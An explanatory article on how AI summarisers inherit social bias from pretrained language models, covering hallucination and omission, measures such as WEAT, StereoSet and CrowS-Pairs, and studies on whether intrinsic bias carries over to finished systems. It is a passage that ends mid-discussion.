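# Social bias that AI summarisers inherit from pretrained language models, and human review of their summaries

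## What a summariser takes over from a pretrained language model

Automatic summarisers are computer programs that produce a shorter text from a longer one. People use them on news articles, meeting transcripts, financial reports and medical records. Most current summarisers are built on a pretrained language model, a neural network that engineers train on a large body of general text before giving it a particular task. *Bias and limitations*, a lesson from Hugging Face, a company that distributes such models, states that researchers often collect enough text by scraping everything they can find on the internet, the best along with the worst.

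Pretraining text includes the ways people habitually write about men and women, ethnic groups, older people and disabled people. A network that learns to predict this text also learns those habits, which can lead to social bias, an unwarranted systematic difference in how a system treats or describes people according to their social group. Bias is "inherited" when it comes from the pretrained model rather than from anything the summariser's builders added.

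### One document, step by step

Here is an invented news item: "Amina Yusuf, chief engineer at the Northgate bus depot, told councillors that eleven buses need new brakes. She added that the depot may have to close for two weeks."

In *Text Summarization with Pretrained Encoders*, Liu and Lapata (2019) describe a summariser they built on BERT, a language model from Google. The summariser first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. BERT's vocabulary holds about 30,000 tokens, so a rare surname may be split into several. The summariser also puts a special marker at the start of each sentence.

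Next, the program looks up an embedding for each token. An embedding is a vector, a list of numbers that represents a word, sentence or document. In this design the program adds three vectors for every token:

input vector = token embedding + position embedding + sentence embedding

The position embedding records where the token is in the text, and the sentence embedding helps to tell neighbouring sentences apart. The sums then pass through a stack of layers, each of which revises every token's vector using the other tokens' vectors. By the last layer, the vector for "engineer" also reflects "depot" and "brakes", and the vector at each sentence marker represents its whole sentence. This part of the system, the encoder, turns text into vectors for the rest to use.

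From here Liu and Lapata take two routes. In one, a small final layer gives each sentence a score between 0 and 1, and the program copies out the three highest-scoring sentences. In the other, a second network called a decoder writes new text one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given the document and the words already written:

p(next token | document, summary so far)

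The numbers in BERT's embeddings and layers come from pretraining. Its makers hid about 15% of the tokens in a collection of 11,038 unpublished books and the English Wikipedia, and adjusted the network until it predicted the hidden tokens well. The numbers in the scoring layer and the decoder come from fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of one task, here news articles with their summaries. Fine-tuning also changes the encoder, but slowly. Liu and Lapata set the encoder's learning rate, which governs the size of each adjustment, at least fifty times lower than the decoder's.

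Some of the bias in a BERT encoder is easy to see before fine-tuning, because the model can still fill in blanks in sentences. Hugging Face's staff wrote the description *BERT base model (cased)* because BERT's makers had not written one. It lists the model's most likely endings for "The man worked as a" as lawyer, waiter, cop, detective and doctor. For "The woman worked as a", they are nurse (with a probability of 17%), waitress, maid, housekeeper and cook. Researchers have since devised numerical tests for such associations. Hugging Face adds that the bias will affect every fine-tuned version of the model, but it gives no measurements from any of them.

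### What a summary can get wrong

An extractive summary copies sentences from the source, while an abstractive summary uses new ones. Real systems lie between the two. In the bus depot example, an extractive summary might repeat the first sentence. An abstractive one might read, "Somali-born engineer Amina Yusuf says eleven buses need new brakes."

The item gives no birthplace, so "Somali-born" is a hallucination, a statement that the source does not support. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) divides hallucinations into intrinsic ones, which garble material from the source, and extrinsic ones, which add material from outside it. "Somali-born" is extrinsic, and by the paper's definition it would be a hallucination even if it were true.

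Now suppose the summary reads, "A woman from the bus depot says eleven buses need new brakes." The source supports every word, but the summary leaves out that she is the chief engineer and that the depot may close. These missing facts are omissions because they matter to the reader. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that an omission leaves no words in the summary to inspect, so checking each statement against the source will not catch it.

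Omissions are common in recent systems. In *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and Seddighzadeh, 2026), two doctors reviewed AI summaries of 25 hospital admissions, using a program that flagged sentences that might be missing. The summaries had an average of 5.6 clinically meaningful omissions each that at least one doctor confirmed.

The two faults can overlap. A summary that turned "may have to close" into "will close" would drop the uncertainty and so make an unsupported statement. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) counts that kind of lost qualifier as a hallucination.

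### From BERT to a plain instruction

In Liu and Lapata's abstractive system, only the encoder was pretrained, and the decoder started from random numbers. BART and PEGASUS, which followed, had both parts pretrained. Lewis, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *BART*, blanked out stretches of text and shuffled the sentences in documents, then trained an encoder and a decoder together to restore the originals. They used 160 gigabytes of news, books, stories and web text. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *PEGASUS*, used a task closer to summarising. They removed whole sentences that seemed important and trained the model to write them back. One of their two text collections held 1.5 billion articles from sites ranging from respected newspapers to high-school papers and blogs. After pretraining, PEGASUS needed only a thousand article-summary pairs to beat the best earlier results on six datasets.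 Most of what a model contains after training on so few summaries must come from pretraining.

In the third design, the user gives a general model the document and an instruction such as "Summarize the above article in 2 sentences." The user doesn't need to fine-tune the model on summaries first. In *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) asked people to compare summaries produced this way with those of fine-tuned systems on recent CNN and BBC articles. The readers strongly preferred the instructed model's summaries.

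Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, compared ten general models and traced their ability to summarise more to instruction tuning than to size. In instruction tuning, developers train a model further on many tasks phrased as requests. On BBC articles, raters judged 97% of the best instruction-tuned model's summaries faithful to the source, against 57% for a fine-tuned PEGASUS, although poor example summaries in the fine-tuning data probably account for some of that gap. Those models are now outdated, but *An Evaluation of Large Language Models on Text Summarization Tasks* (2025) also tests newer models with instructions but no sample summaries.

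The designs all start from a pretrained model but differ in how much task-specific training follows, and in who does it. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, conclude that every system adapted from a pretrained model inherits that model's defects, including models that users adapt only by instruction. Goyal and colleagues point out that a fine-tuned summariser imitates the style of the summaries in its dataset, while an instructed one falls back on behaviour from pretraining or instruction tuning. If anything, then, the move to instructed models removed a stage of training that could have masked what the model learned in pretraining, or added bias of its own.

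### How much of a summary comes from pretraining

Some of what a summariser inherits is useful. When Lewis and colleagues gave BART a news story about power cuts by the utility PG&E, the summary placed the cuts in California, a detail the model could supply from background knowledge. But its summary of a story about coral reefs credited the research to the journal *Science*, which the source did not support. In both cases the model filled a gap with something plausible, and a stereotype can enter a summary in the same way.

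Xu and Durrett (2021), in *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution*, estimated how often BART's words depend on the document at all. At each step they compared the full summariser's prediction with those of two systems that could not see the document: the original pretrained BART, and the fine-tuned summariser with its input removed. If neither could match the full system, the word needed the document. If both could, it followed from general patterns of language, as "Obama" follows "Barack". On one-sentence summaries of BBC articles the results were:

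| Which systems matched without the document | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| Neither (the document was needed) | 69.6% |
| Both | 17.6% |
| Only the pretrained model | 2.5% |
| Only the fine-tuned summariser | 2.1% |

The remaining 8% or so fell between the categories. Xu and Durrett read the two small groups as clear signs of bias from the pretraining and fine-tuning text, where "bias" means any skew in the data, not specifically a social one. The source does dominate, but the shares are less reassuring than they look because they count tokens, many of them words like "of" and "the", and one wrong noun about a person is enough to do damage. Pretraining also affects the 69.6%, since the model processes the document through pretrained embeddings.

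In *Does Pretraining for Summarization Require Knowledge Transfer?*, however, Krishna, Bigham and Lipton (2021) pretrained a small model on nonsense sentences made of random three-letter "words", then fine-tuned it on real summaries. They scored its output by overlap with human-written summaries. On news highlights and basketball reports, pretraining on nonsense gave on average 95% of the gain from ordinary pretraining. So a good part of what pretraining contributes is not knowledge about the world, and in principle a developer could get that part without the stereotypes. But on two datasets with very short summaries, the figure fell to 37%. Krishna and colleagues did not measure social bias, and the systems people use still learn from real text.

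### Two kinds of harm

In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that researchers often leave the word "bias" undefined. They sorted the papers by the type of harm each addressed. Allocational harm arises when a system distributes resources or opportunities, such as loans or jobs, unfairly. Representational harm arises when a system portrays a group less favourably than others, demeans it or fails to recognise that it exists.

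A summary can cause allocational or representational harm. If a summary of a care record leaves out a woman's difficulty in walking, and an official then grants her fewer hours of help, she has lost a resource. If a summary reduces a chief engineer to "a woman from the bus depot", the description itself is the harm, whether or not she also loses a resource. Allocational harm is harder to establish because someone has to trace the summary's effect on a decision. Thirty of the 146 papers that Blodgett and colleagues surveyed gave it as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Blodgett and colleagues insist that demeaning description matters in its own right, and *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) says it often contributes to unequal allocation.

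Unequal visibility can be classed as either an allocational or a representational harm. Steen and Markert (2023), in *Bias in News Summarization*, treat visibility as a resource, and women lose some of it if readers get their news through summaries that mention women less readily than equally prominent men. Blodgett and colleagues would class at least the extreme case, where a group disappears altogether, as a representational harm.

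### Bias that was already in the source

A difference between groups in a set of summaries may come from the source articles rather than the summariser. Steen and Markert counted gendered words in two standard collections of news articles and found that 62% were male in one and 74% in the other. Articles with more male words also leaned towards sport, and those with more female words towards family.

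To show how this can mislead, Steen and Markert scored some very simple programs on a scale where 0 means that male and female words appear equally often. A program that picks three sentences at random cannot favour either gender, yet it scored 0.15 and 0.24 on the two collections. When they compared its summaries with the articles' own balance instead, the scores dropped to 0.02 and 0.00. They also wrote a deliberately sexist program that favoured male words in sports stories and female words in family stories. On the first collection, it scored 0.02 on the uncorrected measure, the best of any program they tested. Even on the corrected measure, it scored as less biased there than a program that ignored gender and took more sentences from sports stories.

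A faithful summariser therefore repeats the bias of its source. Whether it should is a question of values. Steen and Markert reject a standard of equal mention for every group, because the summariser would have to counteract its source and would report it less accurately. They ask instead that the summariser add no bias of its own. In one of their examples, they gave an executive in a news story a woman's name, Melissa Levin, and BART's summary called her the company's first female executive, which the article did not support.

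Researchers who build these systems have warned of inherited bias for years. *Exploring Neural Models for Query-Focused Summarization* (2021) states that BART carries biases from its pretraining data, that the researchers had not tested their summarisers for them, and that users should be aware of the problem. *AdvSumm* (2025) gives the link between personal names and nationalities as an example of inherited bias, and *What Makes Decoder-Based Sentence Embeddings Strong?* (2026) repeats the warning for embeddings made from web text. A summariser may carry social bias from pretraining, so a person should check its summaries against their sources before release.

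## Measuring social associations inside a language model

The jobs that BERT predicts for "the man" and "the woman" illustrate an association. To measure how strong it is and compare it with another model's, researchers use intrinsic measures, which they compute from a model's embeddings or word probabilities before the model performs any task. A score taken from the original pretrained model reflects pretraining and any flaws in the test, but not the summariser's fine-tuning data.

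### How word use becomes geometry

In English text, "nurse" tends to appear near "she" and "her" more often than near "he" and "his". GloVe, an embedding method older than BERT, gives each word one fixed vector. The similarity between two vectors depends on how likely the two words are to appear close together, so "nurse" can end up nearer to "she" than "engineer" does, although nobody gave the program a rule about nurses or women.

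The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (length of u × length of v)

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. In two dimensions, (4, 3) and (3, 4) have a cosine of 24/25, or 0.96, while (4, 3) and (−3, 4) have a cosine of 0. The same calculation applies to GloVe's vectors, which have up to 300 numbers each.

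### The Word Embedding Association Test

Psychologists study unspoken associations with the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words into categories under time pressure. Faster sorting suggests a stronger association. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, replaced reaction times with cosines between word vectors. *Science* published their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) in 2017.

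The test needs two lists of target words, X and Y, and two lists of attribute words, A and B. Each target word w gets a score:

s(w, A, B) = mean cosine of w with the words in A − mean cosine of w with the words in B

Suppose X contains two career words, "engineer" and "manager", and Y contains two care words, "nurse" and "carer". A is a list of male words and B is a list of female words. If "engineer" has a mean cosine of 0.5 with the male words and 0.3 with the female words, it scores 0.2. If "manager" scores 0.1, "nurse" −0.2 and "carer" −0.1, the career words average 0.15 and the care words average −0.15, a difference of 0.30.

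The effect size, d, divides that difference by the standard deviation of all the target words' scores:

d = (mean score in X − mean score in Y) / standard deviation of the scores in X and Y together

The sample standard deviation of the four scores is about 0.183, so d is about 1.64. Researchers conventionally call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the lists are of equal length, d cannot exceed 2.

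A permutation test then measures how often a random regrouping of the target words would separate them at least as well. Four words can form two labelled pairs in six ways, and only the actual grouping gives a difference this large. The p-value is therefore one in six, or about 0.17, well above the usual threshold of 0.05, so even a very large effect size is weak evidence with four words. With eight words in each list there are 12,870 groupings, and a result can be much more convincing.

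The effect size also does not measure how large the differences in cosine are. If every score in the example were a hundred times smaller, the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor and d would still be 1.64. A high d means that the two lists separate cleanly, but the gap between them may be small.

Caliskan and colleagues ran the test on GloVe vectors built from 840 billion tokens of web text. Male names were closer to career words such as "salary" and female names to family words such as "wedding", with an effect size of 1.81. In the human version of that test, 38,797 people showed an effect size of 0.72. Caliskan and colleagues warn against comparing the two figures directly, because the "subjects" in their experiment are words, not people. They repeated their experiments on word2vec vectors trained on Google News and again found large and significant effects.

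Some of these associations are accurate. For 50 occupations, Caliskan and colleagues compared how strongly each job's vector was associated with female words with the share of women who did the job in the United States, and found a correlation of 0.90. A WEAT score therefore mixes prejudice with fact, and the two cannot be separated from the score alone. The distinction matters less for a summariser, because even a true statistic about engineers can mislead when the document is about one engineer.

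WEAT can only find biases that someone has thought to test for. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) gives the example of an American expert who might never think to test for caste and so would miss a bias against certain Indian surnames. Research has concentrated on a few groups. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (Ghosh and Wilson, 2025) reviewed 189 papers on bias in AI and found that 79.9% studied gender, but only 20.6% studied age and 19.1% religion. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) advises caution with WEAT because Ethayarajh and others proved in 2019 that it systematically overestimates bias.

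### From words to sentences

GloVe has one vector for "nurse", but BERT computes a new one for each sentence the word appears in. To test models like BERT, May, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, put each word into sentences chosen to add little meaning, such as "This is Katie" and "Adam is there". They then applied the WEAT formula to the vectors for whole sentences and called this the Sentence Encoder Association Test, or SEAT. Longer sentences also let them test ideas that single words cannot express, such as attitudes to a woman who "is an engineer with superior technical skills".

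May and colleagues tried seven encoders, with very mixed results. On the career and family test, averaged GloVe vectors had an effect size of 1.74 and BERT only 0.08. The study also included a control unrelated to people, in which flowers should be closer to pleasant words than insects are. With single words, BERT scored a non-significant 0.22 on this control, and ELMo, another model of the time, scored −0.03. Because the test missed this expected association, BERT's low score on the career and family test is weak evidence that it lacks the gender stereotype.

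Some individual results were also odd. One test checks whether a model associates men with maths and women with the arts, and a second replaces maths with science, so the two should give similar results. BERT's p-values on the sentence versions were 0.00001 for maths and 0.14 for science. Three tests of European American and African American names use progressively shorter word lists, which should make significance harder to reach, but ELMo's p-values fell from 1 to 0.97 to 0.0001.

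May and colleagues suggest two possible causes. The "empty" sentences may carry more meaning for an encoder than for a person, and cosine may be a poor measure of similarity between sentence vectors. They conclude that SEAT can detect bias but cannot show that it is absent.

Later work supports both suspicions. *Mind Your Bias* (2022) compared template sentences with real Reddit comments. In one version of the names test, BERT's score fell from 0.81 with the templates to 0.22 with the comments. The model and the tested words were the same, so most of the drop came from the surrounding text.

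### Correcting the geometry

Cosine similarity may be a poor measure of association in many language models because their word vectors bunch together in a narrow cone, a condition called anisotropy. Nearly every pair of words then looks similar. WEAT, which relies on cosine similarity, works best when the vectors point in all directions.

Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, measured the problem by taking 2,000 random vectors from each of seven models and averaging the cosine between pairs. The average was 0.059 for word2vec, 0.821 for BERT and 0.997 for GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI. In GPT-2, almost all vectors point the same way, so a WEAT score depends on tiny differences between cosines close to 1.

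Their correction, called whitening, changes each vector x as follows:

z = Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

Here μ is the average vector in a large sample of text, and Σ describes how much the vectors vary in each direction and how those variations are correlated. Subtracting μ centres the vectors at zero. Multiplying by Σ^(−1/2) shrinks them along directions in which they vary a lot and stretches them along directions in which they vary little.

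Ono and colleagues ran the ten original WEAT tests on each model before and after whitening, which gave 70 comparisons. After whitening, twelve results were no longer significant and ten were newly significant. Eight of the twelve came from tests on racial groups, including all three of BERT's. But BERT's association of men with science and women with the arts grew from 0.48 to 1.15 and became significant.

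A control test suggests that the corrected score is often the right one. Before whitening, GPT-2 had an effect size of −0.87 on a test in which musical instruments should score as more pleasant than weapons, so its vectors appeared to favour weapons. After whitening, the effect size was 1.05, in the expected direction. Whitening also brought GPT-2's cosines much closer to human judgements of word similarity, raising the correlation on one set of word pairs from 0.263 to 0.620. The case is weaker for BERT, because its match with human judgements improved for words but got slightly worse for sentences, which are closer to what a summariser handles. All seven models are also several years old.

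*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) applies WEAT to two current models, Gemma-embedding and Qwen3-embedding. The researchers used 20 job postings with "agentic" language, which stresses qualities such as independence, and 20 with "communal" language, which stresses care for others. The agentic postings were closer to male words and the communal ones to female words, with large effect sizes of 1.01 to 1.45. The pattern that Caliskan and colleagues found in GloVe therefore also appears in these newer models. The researchers call the result indirect evidence, however, because the chat models whose behaviour they studied are not the models they tested with WEAT.

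### Filling in a blank

Another approach uses BERT's word predictions instead of cosines. BERT learned to predict hidden words, so a researcher can hide a word in a sentence and compare the probabilities BERT gives to "he" and "she". The raw probabilities are misleading because "he" may be the likelier word in any sentence with that structure. *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (Kurita, Vyas and colleagues, 2019) corrects for this base rate.

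To test "programmer", they first take the probability of "he" in "___ is a programmer". They then hide the job as well and take the probability of "he" in "___ is a ___". The association is the logarithm of the first probability divided by the second:

association = log(probability with the job shown / probability with the job hidden)

They do the same for "she", and the bias score is the difference between the two associations. Suppose "he" has a probability of 0.60 with the job shown and 0.40 with it hidden, while "she" has 0.10 and 0.20. Showing the job makes "he" one and a half times as likely and "she" half as likely. The score is log 1.5 − log 0.5, or about 1.10 with natural logarithms. Without the correction it would be log 6, or about 1.79, and part of that would reflect only how common "he" is.

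Kurita and colleagues ran five of the WEAT tests on BERT. None of the results was significant at the 0.01 level when they used cosines, but all five were when they used the probability score, including the flowers and insects control. The effect size for career and family words rose from 0.50 with cosines to 1.13 with the probability score.

Names made many of the template sentences ungrammatical, so the probability test used "he", "she" and phrases such as "black people" instead. Because both the words and the method changed, their effects are hard to tell apart.

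A second experiment shows that the correction has limits. Kurita and colleagues took 1,000 high-paying jobs from the payroll of a county in Maryland and found that BERT associated 88.5% of the job titles more strongly with "he" than with "she". BERT also associated 80.0% of positive character traits and 78.9% of negative ones more strongly with "he". Because good and bad traits lean male to almost the same degree, some of the lean in the job titles must be a general preference for "he" that the correction did not remove. The excess over 80% is therefore better evidence of a stereotype about well-paid work than the full 88.5%.

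### Choosing between two sentences

WEAT and the blank-filling test depend on word lists and artificial templates. Two collections from 2020 use sentences written by online workers in the United States.

*StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020) contains 16,995 test items about gender, profession, race and religion. Some items have a blank, as in "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", with the options "soft" (a stereotype), "determined" (its opposite) and "fish" (nonsense). In the others, the model chooses which of three sentences should follow a given sentence. The stereotype score, ss, is the percentage of items on which the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotype than to its opposite, and the ideal score is 50.

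A model that chose at random would also score 50, so StereoSet includes a language score, lms, the percentage of items on which the model prefers a meaningful option to nonsense. The two combine as follows:

combined score = lms × min(ss, 100 − ss) / 50

GPT-2 Large, the biggest version of GPT-2 that Nadeem and colleagues tested, had a language score of 88.3 and a stereotype score of 60.1, which gives a combined score of 88.3 × 39.9 / 50, or about 70.5 out of 100. In general, they found that the better a model was at language, the more it preferred stereotypes.

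One baseline makes the stereotype scores harder to interpret. A simple program that always picks the option with the more negative tone scored 60.8, slightly above GPT-2. A score of about 60 could therefore come partly from a tendency to pick negative sentences, whoever they are about. GPT-2 may not work that way, but the score alone cannot rule it out.

Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020), in *CrowS-Pairs*, took the opposite approach and changed the group while keeping the description the same. One of their 1,508 pairs calls a discovery "one you wouldn't expect from a female astrophysicist", and the other sentence has "male" instead. Comparing the probability of "female" with that of "male" would bring back the base-rate problem. Nangia and colleagues therefore compare the probability of the words that the two sentences share:

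score(sentence) = sum of log P(shared word | all the other words in the sentence)

They hide the shared words one at a time, but never the word for the group. The result is the percentage of pairs in which the more stereotyped sentence scores higher, and again the ideal is 50. BERT scored 60.5, and the two larger models they tested, RoBERTa and ALBERT, scored 64.1 and 67.0.

The results for particular groups are less certain because they are based on fewer pairs. Only 60 pairs are about disability, for example. A model choosing at random would score between about 37% and 63% on these pairs 95% of the time, so BERT's score of 61.7% could be chance, although ALBERT's 81.7% is too high to be explained that way.

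### An audit of the sentences

These percentages mean little if the test sentences are flawed. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021) checked StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and two older collections, WinoBias and Winogender, which test whether a program links "he" or "she" to the right person in a sentence. Four researchers labelled all 120 Winogender items and a random sample of 100 items from each of the other sets, looking for problems that ranged from typing errors to items with no stereotype in them.

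| Collection | Items with no flaws | Items with no flaws, or only basic ones such as bad grammar |
|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, fill in the blank | 6% | 10% |
| StereoSet, choose the next sentence | 0% | 9% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 3% | 7% |
| WinoBias (two parts) | 22% and 38% | 28% and 48% |
| Winogender | 58% | 59% |

The paper's title refers to a StereoSet item about race that begins "I really like Norweigan [sic] salmon". The model must then choose whether an exchange student was the star of the art shows or of the football team. A CrowS-Pairs item compares bets on a Scottish horse and an American horse. The right-hand column of the table shows that correcting the spelling and grammar would fix very few of the items in either collection.

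Some of the flaws push scores in one direction, unlike random noise, which would tend to pull scores towards 50 and hide bias. One CrowS-Pairs item has two versions, in which Vince either "was poor" or "was rich", "so he had very little money". Any competent model should prefer "poor" because the other version makes no sense, but the test counts this preference as a stereotype. Models should choose the sensible option more often as they get better at language, so items like this may explain part of the link between ability and stereotyping.

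Blodgett and colleagues also question the scoring. Nobody has shown that an unbiased model would score 50 on these sentences. Nadeem and colleagues themselves mention an item in which a chef's food is "delicious" or "disgusting", where preferring the stereotype seems reasonable. The scoring also gives an item that describes a horse the same weight as one that repeats a slur.

CrowS-Pairs had reported a check in which online workers approved about 80% of its items. The gap between that figure and the audit's 3% comes largely from the questions asked. The workers judged whether a pair contained a stereotype and differed only in the group it named. The auditors also asked whether the stereotype was harmful, whether the two groups were comparable and whether anyone would write such a sentence. One flaw was enough to fail an item, so the 3% reflects a strict standard. Even so, a difference of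 a few points between two models on these collections isn't good evidence that one is less biased.

Researchers still use both collections. *Dutch CrowS-Pairs* (2025) adapts one to Dutch with the original scoring, and *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) calls the other a foundational work. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) points out another limit, that the short, isolated sentences in CrowS-Pairs cannot capture bias that depends on a longer context. This matters especially for summarising because a summariser's input is nearly always longer than a sentence.

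### Models that pass the obvious tests

Models now used for summaries have usually had instruction tuning, and many have also been trained on human preferences. This training changes how they respond to questions about social groups. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, gave 77 models openings such as "We are" to complete. Nearly all the models with only pretraining favoured the group they were writing as and were hostile to other groups, but only some of the models with further training did this.

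Direct questions reveal little about a model's social associations. *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025) notes that a current model may well reject the premise of a question such as "Are men better at leadership?" Bai and colleagues therefore designed a less direct test, described in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024; journal version 2025). They give a model a list of words and ask it to write one of two names, such as "Ben" or "Julia", next to each. The instructions do not mention stereotypes.

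*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which reuses the test, explains the scoring:

score = share of the first word group matching the stereotype + share of the second group matching it − 1

Suppose there are eight career words and eight family words. If the model pairs seven career words with Ben and six family words with Julia, the score is 0.875 + 0.75 − 1, or 0.625. A model that wrote "Ben" next to every word would score 1 + 0 − 1, or 0, so a general preference for one name doesn't count as a stereotype.

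Bai and colleagues found that models with little bias on direct questions still produced stereotyped pairings across several kinds of stereotype. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) applies the method to the words "transgender" and "cisgender" (not transgender). The models showed no bias when asked directly, but in the pairing test they mostly put negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender", in every language tested.

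Because the test makes the model choose one of the two names, a high score shows a consistent lean, which may be slight. If a model gives "Ben" a 51% probability for every career word and "Julia" a 51% probability for every family word, and always writes the more likely name, it gets the maximum score of 1, although its preferences are almost even. The result also depends on how people run the model. The 2026 study of reasoning found that letting a model reason before it answers reduces implicit bias, but only selectively.

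Not every indirect test finds bias. In *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models*, Herbert, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked six models to name the emotions of people described in 1,000 picture captions, then swapped the people's gender. GPT-5-mini showed no significant difference between men and women on any of 26 emotions. Across all six models, only four of 155 comparisons had a p-value below 0.05, and chance would produce about eight. However, Herbert and colleagues compared totals, so a model that called only the woman fearful in one caption and only the man fearful in another would appear unbiased.

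Bai and colleagues found that the pairing score and the embedding score are related but distinct, and that the pairing score corresponds more closely to the decisions a model later makes. The link between pairing score and decisions was clearest when the model had to choose between two people rather than judge one alone. Much summarising is of the second kind, since a medical or care record usually describes one person.

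## Whether bias inside the model predicts bias in the finished system

People who use a summariser are affected by its summaries, so they need an extrinsic measure, which assesses bias in the finished system's output. (The term is unrelated to extrinsic hallucinations.) Intrinsic scores measure bias inside the model, such as in the geometry of its embeddings. They would be a convenient substitute because one score could cover every system built on a model, but this only works if bias carries over from the model to the system. *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022) calls this idea the bias transfer hypothesis.

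### A correlational claim and a causal one

The correlational claim is that systems built on models with higher intrinsic bias scores are more biased. To test it, researchers score several models, build a system on each, and check whether the systems' bias scores rise and fall with the models' scores. The causal claim is that lowering a model's intrinsic bias lowers the bias of the systems built on it. To test this, researchers alter a model's intrinsic bias, build the same system on the original and altered versions, and compare the bias of the two systems.

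The correlational claim and the causal claim can each be true without the other. Suppose the pretraining text and the fine-tuning text both describe most nurses as women. The finished system's mistakes about nurses may then match the pretrained model's associations even though the system learned them from the fine-tuning text. In that case, removing bias from the pretrained model would not reduce those mistakes. Conversely, removing it might help even if intrinsic scores are too noisy to rank models correctly. Someone choosing between two models relies on the correlational claim, while a developer who hopes to remove bias once, for all later users, relies on the causal one.

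### Comparing the scores

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, knew of no earlier research that had confirmed a link between bias inside the model and bias in the finished system. They used two embedding methods similar to GloVe, word2vec and fastText, and fed the vectors to programs for two tasks. The first was coreference resolution, which means working out whom a pronoun refers to, such as "she" in "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming." The second was hate speech detection, which means labelling tweets, here in English and Spanish, as hateful or harmless.

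To get a wide range of bias, the researchers made some sets of word vectors less stereotyped and others more so, either by rebalancing the training text or by pushing word vectors together or apart after training. For each set, they computed a WEAT score and measured how much the finished program's precision and recall differed between groups. Precision is the share of the program's positive answers that are right, and recall is the share of true cases that it finds.

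The 32 comparisons, based on hundreds of trained models, showed only one clear positive relationship, for coreference with word2vec. It was moderate, and it disappeared with fastText. In English hate speech detection, as the WEAT score rose, the recall gap tended to grow when the researchers had moved the vectors directly and to shrink when they had rebalanced the text. Because Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues changed the bias deliberately, their results count against the causal claim as well as the correlational one, at least for WEAT and these older embeddings.

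Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022), in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, tested 19 pretrained models, including BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. Their extrinsic measures came from two tasks that involved detecting toxic or hateful text and one that involved continuing sentences from Wikipedia. For each model, they calculated how much each measure varied across genders, races or religions.

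Comparing two intrinsic measures with four measures of toxicity or sentiment in all three areas gave 24 correlations. A correlation of 1 means that the scores rise together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no straight-line relationship. The results ranged from −0.58 to 0.73; 11 were positive and 13 were negative. Five more correlations, between StereoSet scores and stereotypes in the generated text, were all too weak to be significant.

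### Changing the model first

*On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Jin, Barbieri and colleagues, 2020) provides further support for the causal claim. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa on one task while applying a method that reduces bias. They then discarded the final layer, which produces the labels, and fine-tuned the rest on new data without taking any further steps to reduce bias. They tested this on four tasks and six datasets.

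A hate speech detector is biased if harmless sentences that mention certain groups, such as "I am a Muslim", trigger it more often than other harmless sentences do. Jin and colleagues added up these differences over many groups, so a lower score means less bias. A detector that they trained on one set of posts from the social network Gab scored 21.5. When they first trained it on other Gab posts, it scored 17.7 without bias reduction in that first stage and 10.0 with it. Much of the benefit of bias reduction therefore remained after the second round of training.

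The effect was weaker when the first stage used different data. With posts from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, the score on Gab was 12.2 with bias reduction and 14.0 without it, compared with 20.0 for a detector trained only on Gab. Most of that improvement came from the extra training. In a test where the first stage was guessing occupations and the second was resolving pronouns, the final system was more biased than one with no first stage, although bias reduction made the increase smaller.

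Jin and colleagues reduced a working classifier's bias, not an intrinsic bias score. Their experiments show that an encoder can stay less biased after fine-tuning, but not whether lowering a WEAT score would have the same effect.

Steed and colleagues tested the intrinsic version directly, also with RoBERTa. One of their programs predicted which of 28 occupations a person had from an online biography with the pronouns removed. The other labelled comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages as toxic or not. For the biographies, the intrinsic measure was how strongly RoBERTa linked each occupation with "she" or "he". For the comments, it was how negative RoBERTa's words were when it filled in a blank about, say, a gay or Muslim person.

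Consistent with the hypothesis, intrinsic and extrinsic bias had a correlation of 0.43 across the occupations and 0.59 across 50 terms for social groups. But when Steed and colleagues altered the model before fine-tuning, the bias in the finished programs barely changed. After they reduced the gender associations in the embeddings, the program still recognised surgeons 1.3 times as often from "he" biographies as from "she" biographies. When they replaced all of RoBERTa's pretrained numbers with random ones, the pattern of bias across occupations still had a correlation of 0.93 with the original pattern. For the toxicity program, the correlation was 0.64.

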